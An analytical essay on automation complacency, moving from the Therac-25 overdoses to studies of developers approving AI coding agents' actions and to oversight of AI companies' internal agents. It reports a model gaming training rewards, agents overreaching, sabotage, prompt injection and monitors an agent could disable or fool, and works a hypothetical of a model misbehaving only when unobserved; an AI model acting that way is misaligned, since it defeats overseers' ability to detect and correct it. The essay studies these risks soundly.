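In a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times, Mikey Dickerson uses the case to warn about relying on people to approve AI systems' actions. He writes that Therac-25 operators restarted the machine "dozens or hundreds of times a day", until confirmation lost its meaning. "Hundreds" is probably an exaggeration. Leveson and Turner mention one clinic that averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and Rose cites a report of up to four error messages a day at Marietta.

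Even so, there is good evidence that operators became used to harmless alarms. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Most did not involve patient safety, and a technician or physicist would get the machine working again.

The messages also gave operators little information. Many consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. A sheet on the side of the Tyler machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, that AECL had expected these messages to appear only during development.

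The program also treated some dangerous errors as minor. A serious error was supposed to cause a "suspend", which required the operator to reset the machine. A "pause" kept the settings and let the operator continue by pressing one key, up to five times. In the overdoses at Hamilton, at Tyler, and at Yakima in 1987, the machine paused instead of suspending.

Operators habituated to the machine's messages barely read them, so clearer and rarer messages would help. Operators who trust the machine too much may read the whole display carefully and believe it. They need another source of information to catch a false reading.

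The Therac-25's operators had reason to do both, but habituation can't fully explain why they pressed P. The screen showed "no dose" at Hamilton and about 3 per cent of the requested dose at Tyler. An operator who read either display carefully would have concluded that the patient still needed treatment. Giving the rest of an interrupted dose immediately could be normal practice, according to Computing Cases, a website for teaching computer ethics.

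The readings were low because the intense beam overwhelmed the ion chambers, the instruments that measured the dose. Even Hager, who already knew that the machine was overdosing people, was briefly misled when he measured the beam after reproducing the fault. His instrument read about 804 rads before he realised that it too had reached its limit, and he eventually put the dose at more than 4,000. An operator who saw a low number had no such warning, and the number looked much the same whether the machine had delivered too little radiation or far too much, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island looked the same in the safe state and the dangerous one.

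The patient's reaction was the only independent evidence operators had. At Tyler, the operator pressed P in March, when she couldn't see or hear the patient, but went straight into the room in April, when the intercom worked. This suggests that the broken equipment mattered in March, although by April she also knew that another patient had been hurt after the same message. The April patient died after a single exposure, so no response to the message could have saved him.

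The strongest evidence of complacency at Tyler is that the hospital treated a patient while neither monitor was working. Leveson and Turner don't say who knew about this or how long it had lasted. The operator who testified about becoming insensitive also said her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible, and someone who believed that would see a broken intercom as an inconvenience.

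The earlier standard for checking, *pL* > *c*, gives a rough idea of whether operators should have spoken to the patient before pressing P. Suppose that 11 machines each stopped four times a day, 250 days a year, for two years, for a total of 22,000 stops. With six overdoses, about one stop in 3,700 was dangerous. If asking the patient takes two minutes and reliably reveals an injury, staff would spend about 120 hours asking for each dangerous stop. Asking is worthwhile because another exposure would clearly be worse than losing that time.

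A hospital could therefore have justified a rule that operators must always ask, but only if it knew that overdoses happened at all. An individual operator had even less chance of working this out. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that designers can't rely on operators to verify a machine without giving them a way to detect its errors. She adds that operators often get blamed when the real problem is the design.

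A limit on retries would have helped even if the operator suspected nothing. Computing Cases describes a 1990 conference talk in which a lawyer and radiation therapist asked how many attempts to resume treatment were too many. If the Hamilton clinic had allowed only two attempts, the patient would have escaped three of the five exposures. After that accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate errors end the treatment, with no option to press P. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three.

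### Trust among physicists and at AECL

The hospital physicists were better placed than the operators to find the fault, and one of them, Still, suspected the right kind of failure almost immediately. He stayed late to test the machine, but its safety system shut off the beam whenever he changed a setting. He told Rose that he raised the matter with colleagues and a professional organisation, and that AECL then warned him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

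The physicist at Yakima later wrote that the staff hadn't believed their first patient had received an overdose, because AECL had claimed such a large improvement in safety. They relied on AECL's figure, which they couldn't check, and they didn't know about the earlier injuries. When AECL wrote to hospitals after the Hamilton accident telling them to inspect their turntables, it didn't mention that a patient had been hurt.

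AECL has the weakest excuse, because it had the program and heard from several of the hospitals. Its 1983 safety analysis set out the ways the machine could fail, but assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

If that figure was a chance per treatment, supporting it would take about 250 million verified treatments without a failure, using the uniform prior from the earlier example. Leveson says the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and she thinks AECL was wrong to take this reliability as proof of safety. Even 50,000 treatments without a failure would support an estimate of only about 1 in 50,000.

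AECL also had earlier hints of trouble. Its quality control manager testified that staff had twice found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode in 1985 and thought they had fixed it. Leveson and Turner can't say whether the problem was related to the fault at Tyler, but they found that AECL had no adequate system for following up reports of suspected accidents.

AECL was complacent by the definition used for operators, because it checked its software far less than the risk warranted. But excessive trust may not explain everything it did, since a company facing a lawsuit also has financial and legal reasons to deny that its product injured anyone. When Hager asked about other overdoses after the first Tyler accident, AECL's staff said they knew of none, although the company had already investigated the one at Hamilton. Confidence in the software could explain that answer only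 if the staff believed the Hamilton injury had some other cause.

In her 2017 article, Leveson writes that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a risk calculation to convince decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. People often went on believing the calculation after the first losses. Because she studied only accidents, this doesn't show how often such calculations are wrong, but it does suggest that investigators should ask what a calculation left out before they use it to dismiss an injury.

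### The hardware returns

In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, the FDA had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The following month, physicists from the hospitals met AECL and the regulators in Toronto. According to Rose, AECL proposed only software changes, but the physicists also insisted on a hardware monitor that would measure each pulse and shut the beam off if the dose was too high, whatever the program was doing.

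The final plan included this monitor and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. It also replaced the cryptic messages and made every dose-related error suspend the treatment, so operators could no longer continue by pressing P.

After AECL had modified the Yakima machine, hospital physicist David Judd and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident with it. They fired the beam into hard plastic while they disconnected the safety devices one by one, reactivated the up-arrow key and reloaded the old software. The monitor still shut the machine down.

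## Experiments and usage records of people supervising AI coding agents

An AI coding agent uses a language model to write software, run commands, edit files and fetch material from the internet. A supervising developer can catch its mistakes at two points. Many agents stop before a risky action and show a permission prompt, so the developer can approve or refuse the action. The developer can also check the finished code before anyone uses it.

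Complacency is easier to study here than in a cockpit. The software logs every click, and researchers can plant a fault without endangering anyone.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

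The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also tried the same commands on "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both refused 137 commands.

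| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A human check on top of the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only slightly, from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 that got past the classifier. They caught six, perhaps because some commands looked harmless and so both missed them, much as two pilots can miss the same fault.

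Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop predicts this decline, which resembles how Therac-25 operators got used to harmless malfunction messages. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start, for example by giving the agent more to do and reading less of its work.

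By the earlier standard for checking, *pL* > *c*, the testers had little reason to be careful. They worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so *L*, their loss from a missed command, was close to zero. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably catch more than 13.6 per cent, but she would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier.

Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative while announcing that the product would become the default. It doesn't report how often testers or the classifier refused safe commands in the experiment, and a classifier that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. In ordinary use, however, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post. It also missed 17 per cent of 52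 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

### What an approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users approve them by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

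The rate can't show this by itself. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous prompts that a user wrongly approves, and *f* the share of safe prompts that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3 per cent of the safe ones because they would rather do something else. A user who catches every dangerous command would approve 96.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 97.0 per cent for a user who catches none. These approval rates are too close to show which user is catching the dangerous commands.

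A high approval rate doesn't by itself show complacency, because an automated reviewer that can't get bored can have one too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. It approves about 99 per cent of the requests that reach it, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. To measure complacency, researchers need to know how people respond to dangerous prompts, so an experiment that plants some is more informative than a much larger log of responses to ordinary prompts.

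Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. But a user may reject a safe plan because he prefers another approach, whereas he may have no preference about the single command that a permission prompt usually concerns. The gap between the rejection rates, 39 per cent for plans and 3 per cent for permission prompts, is therefore partly because plans give users more to disagree with.

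Users' settings are better evidence that checking has declined. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The 97 per cent figure leaves out the prompts these users no longer see. Some of these users may be working on isolated machines with nothing worth protecting, where turning off the prompts is sensible.

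Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about approving agents' requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners said that how closely they checked a request depended on its consequences, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from them what to allow would keep allowing requests that a user had approved only because he was tired.

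Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss actions such as deleting data or reading a password file, which may leave no trace in the code.

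Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

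These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and some unexamined approvals are reasonable. But 21 per cent said they often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely, which is harder to defend.

### Defects that passed the tests

People still miss a lot when they check finished code, even though they have more time and information than a developer who approves a bad command after perhaps two seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the built-in tests fail, along with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent: the code was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic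 functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. They did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so most failures had little to do with idleness. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| How the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
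| Tested a specific risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to turn a club member's charges into a running balance, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could ask the agent to "check" its work, or test a cancelled charge, without discovering the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

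Complacency is an unlikely explanation for 14 of the 43 failures, those in the third to fifth rows. Those participants had thought about what might go wrong and tested for it, or had found the defect and couldn't repair it. The six who relied on the required tests fit the definition of complacency best. The 23 who made general checks are hard to classify, because a person who doesn't know what to test may behave just like one who doesn't care.

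Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, although with 36 participants the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It is one of the few studies to measure both programming skill and experience with agents in the same people. The results fit the pattern in aviation and medicine, where expertise in the task protects people somewhat but experience with the automation may not. The comparison by programming skill is also uncertain, because participants rated their own skill and only six were beginners and seven advanced.

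Participants couldn't tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about whether it was fixed by asking how sure they were.

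Time spent was more informative, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, so this doesn't show that participants would have caught a missed defect by looking for five more minutes.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failing tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The feedback loop would predict some decline, but it's surprising that a single success could have such a large effect. I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the drop, because only six people were in the second group and different tasks came at different points in the sequence. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants fixed about 39 per cent of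 the silent defects they met before a visible failure and 40 per cent of those after one, so there was no lasting benefit.

Feedback may work better. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. People didn't check more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since no group did both rounds without feedback.

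The tasks were short and nothing depended on the answers. One participant said he would have checked more if the stakes had been high. Success rates also ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the overall figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers wrote.

These defects simulated honest mistakes, but most developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) also failed to notice when an agent deliberately sabotaged their project.

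### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to study how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and when it stops.

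Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's press report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the share of turns interrupted nearly doubles, from 5 to 9 per cent, but experienced users still leave 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

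Comparing interruptions per turn may overstate how closely experienced users supervise the agent. If they give it bigger jobs, each turn contains more actions and more chances to interrupt. If their turns were twice as long as beginners' turns, for example, interrupting 9 per cent of them would be equivalent to interrupting about 4.5 per cent of beginner-length turns, slightly below the beginners' 5 per cent. The beginners would also have had the chance to refuse individual actions.

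Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of them. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but we can't tell from it what they missed in other turns, just as we can't tell from accident files how many problems pilots catch.

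The people with 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product. Someone who distrusted the agent from the start may have quit after ten sessions. Part of the rise in automatic approval could come from cautious users leaving rather than from individuals becoming less cautious.

Still, these records are evidence against the idea that experience simply makes people stop paying attention. The experienced users had given up the prompts, which people handle badly anyway, but they still watched the agent to some extent. Whether that is better depends on the action. If an agent has chosen a clumsy approach, a user can interrupt it and lose only a few minutes, but interrupting is too late once it has deleted the wrong files.

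People were also less involved in harder work. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is probably true. But agents presumably make more mistakes on complex tasks, so checks should be more valuable there. Some of these companies may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

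### Replacing the human approver

AI companies have responded to these habits by handing most approvals to software. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make people less safe, because frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions or write exceptions that are far too broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run nearly any program. Users who keep approving by hand may not understand the consequences, because they are tired of reviewing or lack expertise.

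In OpenAI's system, a coding agent can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any action it tries to take outside. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this reduces prompts to the user with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore gets three prompts instead of 720, and each is much more likely to matter.

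This should reduce habituation, and it may restore some of the care people show towards plans. But the three remaining prompts are the ones the software couldn't settle, and the user sees them without having followed the work. Bainbridge's complaint that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job applies here.

Anthropic cites usage records as evidence that its auto mode is safer than manual approval. Between May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. In 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, the model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database.

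This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and if people follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious unintended harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 100,000, reversing the ranking. These rates are invented, but Anthropic doesn't give the real ones, and without them the comparison can't show which mode causes less harm per session.

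Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action by hand, having a model review the actions, and having users write rules in advance. The users' rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. When an agent did overreach, a person had usually explicitly approved the action at the time. So letting people decide beforehand, when they are fresh and have time to think, isn't obviously better than asking them repeatedly.

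In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. Anthropic had hired outside firms for some of its tests. One, Apollo Research, supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements.

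Neither company presents its classifier as a complete replacement for people. Anthropic wrote in its engineering post that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't a defence against an agent that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. The case for automated review depends on people reading prompts less carefully after they have seen many of them, and it would be much weaker for the rare developer who still reads each one.

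### More code than reviewers can read

Even a willing reviewer can run out of time. Developers normally submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

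The company reached that point in ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
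| Any review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its original level, so changes in share differ from changes in number. Pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent of the total, which is roughly a ninefold increase in number. Those that received a written human comment fell as a share but rose by about two-thirds in number.

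The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number he approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and clicked "approve" on the remaining pull requests. The logs can't confirm this, since a reviewer may read a change thoroughly and have nothing to say about it.

I doubt that "complacency" is the best word for what happened here. The company chose the target, gave each reviewer twice the work, brought in AI reviewers and, late in the period, began letting software approve some changes automatically. A reviewer who approved quickly may have trusted the code too much, or may have had too much else to read. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant would do little about their workload.

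It isn't clear that quality suffered either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch, the company may have been right to use less human time. But developers undo a change only after someone notices it's wrong, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss hidden defects, security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

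The company was unusually keen on AI and let its developers spend without limit on the tools, so few others will have moved as fast. The pressure on reviewers is more widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 per cent of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

Records from open-source projects give a mixed picture of how often people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with an AI tool closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points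 lower for those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap, so a few very prolific contributors may account for most of it. A project that wanted more of its AI-written code reviewed could start with them.

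## What the evidence implies for AI researchers supervising internal models

A company that releases an AI model to the public knows little about most of its users, and some of them will want to do harm. An internal model has far fewer users, and their employer has interviewed them, logs their work and can dismiss them. Most of them mean well, and they understand the model's faults better than almost anyone outside the company. Internal use therefore looks low risk, and a company might reasonably place fewer restrictions on its staff than on its customers.

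This is a good argument about misuse. People who measure a model's hacking abilities, for example, need a version with reduced safeguards, because they can't measure those abilities in a model that refuses to use them. Someone has to do that work, and it should be someone trustworthy.

But a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Let *u* be the chance, per task, that a person sets out to do harm with the model. Let *a* be the chance that the model takes a harmful action unprompted, and *m* the chance that the person supervising it misses that action. When these risks are small, the total per task is roughly

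*u* + *am*.

Suppose that among the public *u* and *a* are both 1 in 10,000 and *m* is a half, so the total is 1.5 in 10,000. If vetting makes *u* a hundred times smaller, the total falls to 0.51 in 10,000. This removes about two-thirds of the risk, and 98 per cent of what remains comes from the model. The numbers are invented, but the more trustworthy the staff are, the larger the model's share of the remaining risk will be.

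Good intentions don't affect *a*, and they lower *m* only if they make people look harder. Skill should lower *m*, though the studies of pilots and radiologists suggest that skilled people still miss plenty. Trust can raise *m* if a company takes a researcher's good judgement as a reason not to have a colleague look as well.

AI companies distinguish misuse by people from harmful actions by the model itself. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's main safety policy had so far come into force mostly over misuse by people. Their report covers harmful actions by the model, a risk they judged very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ways this could happen without a malicious employee, such as a model leaving hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the data that will train its successors.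 In August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Who checks what

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on internal agents. In September 2026 it said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

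An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second monitor reads the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software reviews those and passes about 50 to a person, or one in 2,000.

People couldn't do the first monitor's job, because a billion decisions at two seconds each would take about 556,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for nearly 3,500 people.

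These figures measure how much the software checks. A researcher whose agent leads a project is still supposed to supervise it, and none of the figures shows how much of the agent's work the researcher reads. The figure of one in 47,000 is also not a failure rate, because it leaves out any harmful decisions the monitor allowed and includes any harmless ones it blocked. All the numbers come from Anthropic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company has said it will give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them verify the numbers.

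Code probably gets more human attention than individual actions do. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to describe a typical arrangement. A person ordinarily reviews an agent's code before it is merged into the company's codebase, and usually has to approve any command that isn't on a list of permitted ones. Carlucci and colleagues warn that some of this description is assumption and that a given company may work differently.

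Human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers who are holding up colleagues have a reason to hurry. At Meta, some code apparently gets no human review. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that spoke to Meta staff, reported that changes written by AI and checked only by another AI had been very common in recent months. This evidence is second-hand and concerns Meta's code in general, so it may not describe how Meta's AI researchers work.

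METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI systems, has had the closest outside view of AI companies' internal agents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described how they used and monitored these agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that an agent could in principle disable or fool it. The companies could redact their disclosures or drop out without an announcement. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, so the public version may be more favourable than what it told each company in private.

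METR may also hold useful data on individual habits. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, and asked what permissions they gave agents and how they reviewed the results. It published only the answers about productivity. The unpublished answers would need careful handling, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and people in one of its earlier studies overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. People who misjudge how much time a tool saves may also misjudge how closely they check it.

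METR would like to repeat the survey inside the major AI companies. Until someone does, outsiders cannot say how often researchers there approve an agent's work without reading it.

### Which conditions carry over

The earlier findings on complacency came from particular working conditions, so they apply to AI researchers only to the extent that researchers work under similar conditions.

Internal agents seem reliable enough to make people stop monitoring them. At August's average rate, an agent running continuously on Anthropic's platform would make about 1,100 decisions a day and have one blocked roughly every six weeks. Reliability also depends on the task. METR found agents strongest where progress is easy to verify, such as when rewriting an existing program, and significantly weaker where the work needs strategic judgement. A researcher who learns to trust an agent with programs may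 go on to trust it with research plans. This is the kind of mistake Lee and See meant by trust that lacks specificity.

People supervising agents will almost certainly have competing tasks, because they hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users pursue their own goals while also granting permissions, judging accuracy and trying to foresee side effects. People in the 1993 flight simulation monitored well only when they had nothing else to do, so a researcher who runs five agents while finishing a paper may also monitor poorly.

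The volume of work is also growing. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data since January 2025. More computing power may explain part of the rise, but someone still has to judge the results. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers got twice as many changes to read but still commented on about the same number each month.

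An agent's mistakes can also be hard to recognise, because it presents them as fluently as its correct work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Judging a research plan takes much the same reasoning as writing one, a problem Sánchez described with language models' diagnoses. Checking a plan therefore takes a lot of effort at a time when the supervisor is busy.

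Researchers have an advantage that pilots lack, because they can run automated tests as often as they like with almost no effort. In the inequality *pL* > *c*, the effort of a check, *c*, is therefore sometimes close to zero. But a test finds only the faults that its writer thought of, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the defects that passed the tests. Automated tests also can't establish whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

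Much of the work is also reversible. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had begun to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training, which worked because someone noticed the problem within days. Going back to an earlier version won't retrieve a leaked password or undo an attack on someone else's computer, and it can't help with a fault that nobody has found. Complacency delays the discovery of faults, so it removes part of this protection.

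Researchers seldom have to respond within 83 seconds, as the Sriwijaya crew did. They can stop an agent, think about what it has done and ask a colleague. The pressure on them usually builds more slowly. For example, Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. But agents work fast, so even a supervisor with hours to review their work may do so too late.

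Finally, many AI researchers study how models fail, and METR's survey offers weak evidence that this knowledge helps. METR's own staff reported smaller benefits from AI than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings on overestimation, though they may instead do work that AI helps with less. Other results are discouraging. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of security problems with agents reported more unexamined approvals, and students trained by Bahner and colleagues got better only at catching the type of fault they had practised on. Researchers' knowledge also comes from earlier models, and their company may replace the current one within months.

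These advantages should protect researchers fairly well against mistakes that show up quickly. They offer much less protection against a subtle flaw in an analysis or a safety test, because a supervisor who misses one may never find out, and so has no reason to start checking more.

### When a model expects a check

The machines in the earlier cases failed in the same way whether or not anyone was watching. The antenna cable on the Royal Majesty would have come loose even if the whole crew had been watching it. A language model may behave differently when it is supervised, because its behaviour depends on its input, which can include signs that someone will review the result.

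Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, before the company undid three days of training, Mythos Preview had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic thinks the model had generalised from tasks that did mention one. This shows that the prospect of a reviewer can change what a model writes, but not that the model behaved worse when no one would check.

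Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 run out of 10,000 when it detects that the run will be checked, and in 1 out of 100 when it doesn't. A researcher checks 1,198 runs, with the model detecting the check each time, and finds nothing wrong. Using the uniform prior from earlier, he estimates the chance of failure per run at 1 in 1,200 and stops checking, which the model also detects. He expects fewer than one harmful action over the next 1,000 runs, but there will be about ten.

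This researcher was not complacent. He verified every run until checking no longer seemed worth the effort, but his evidence was about a different situation from the one he then faced. Another thousand checks of the same kind would have misled him further. He needed checks that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use.

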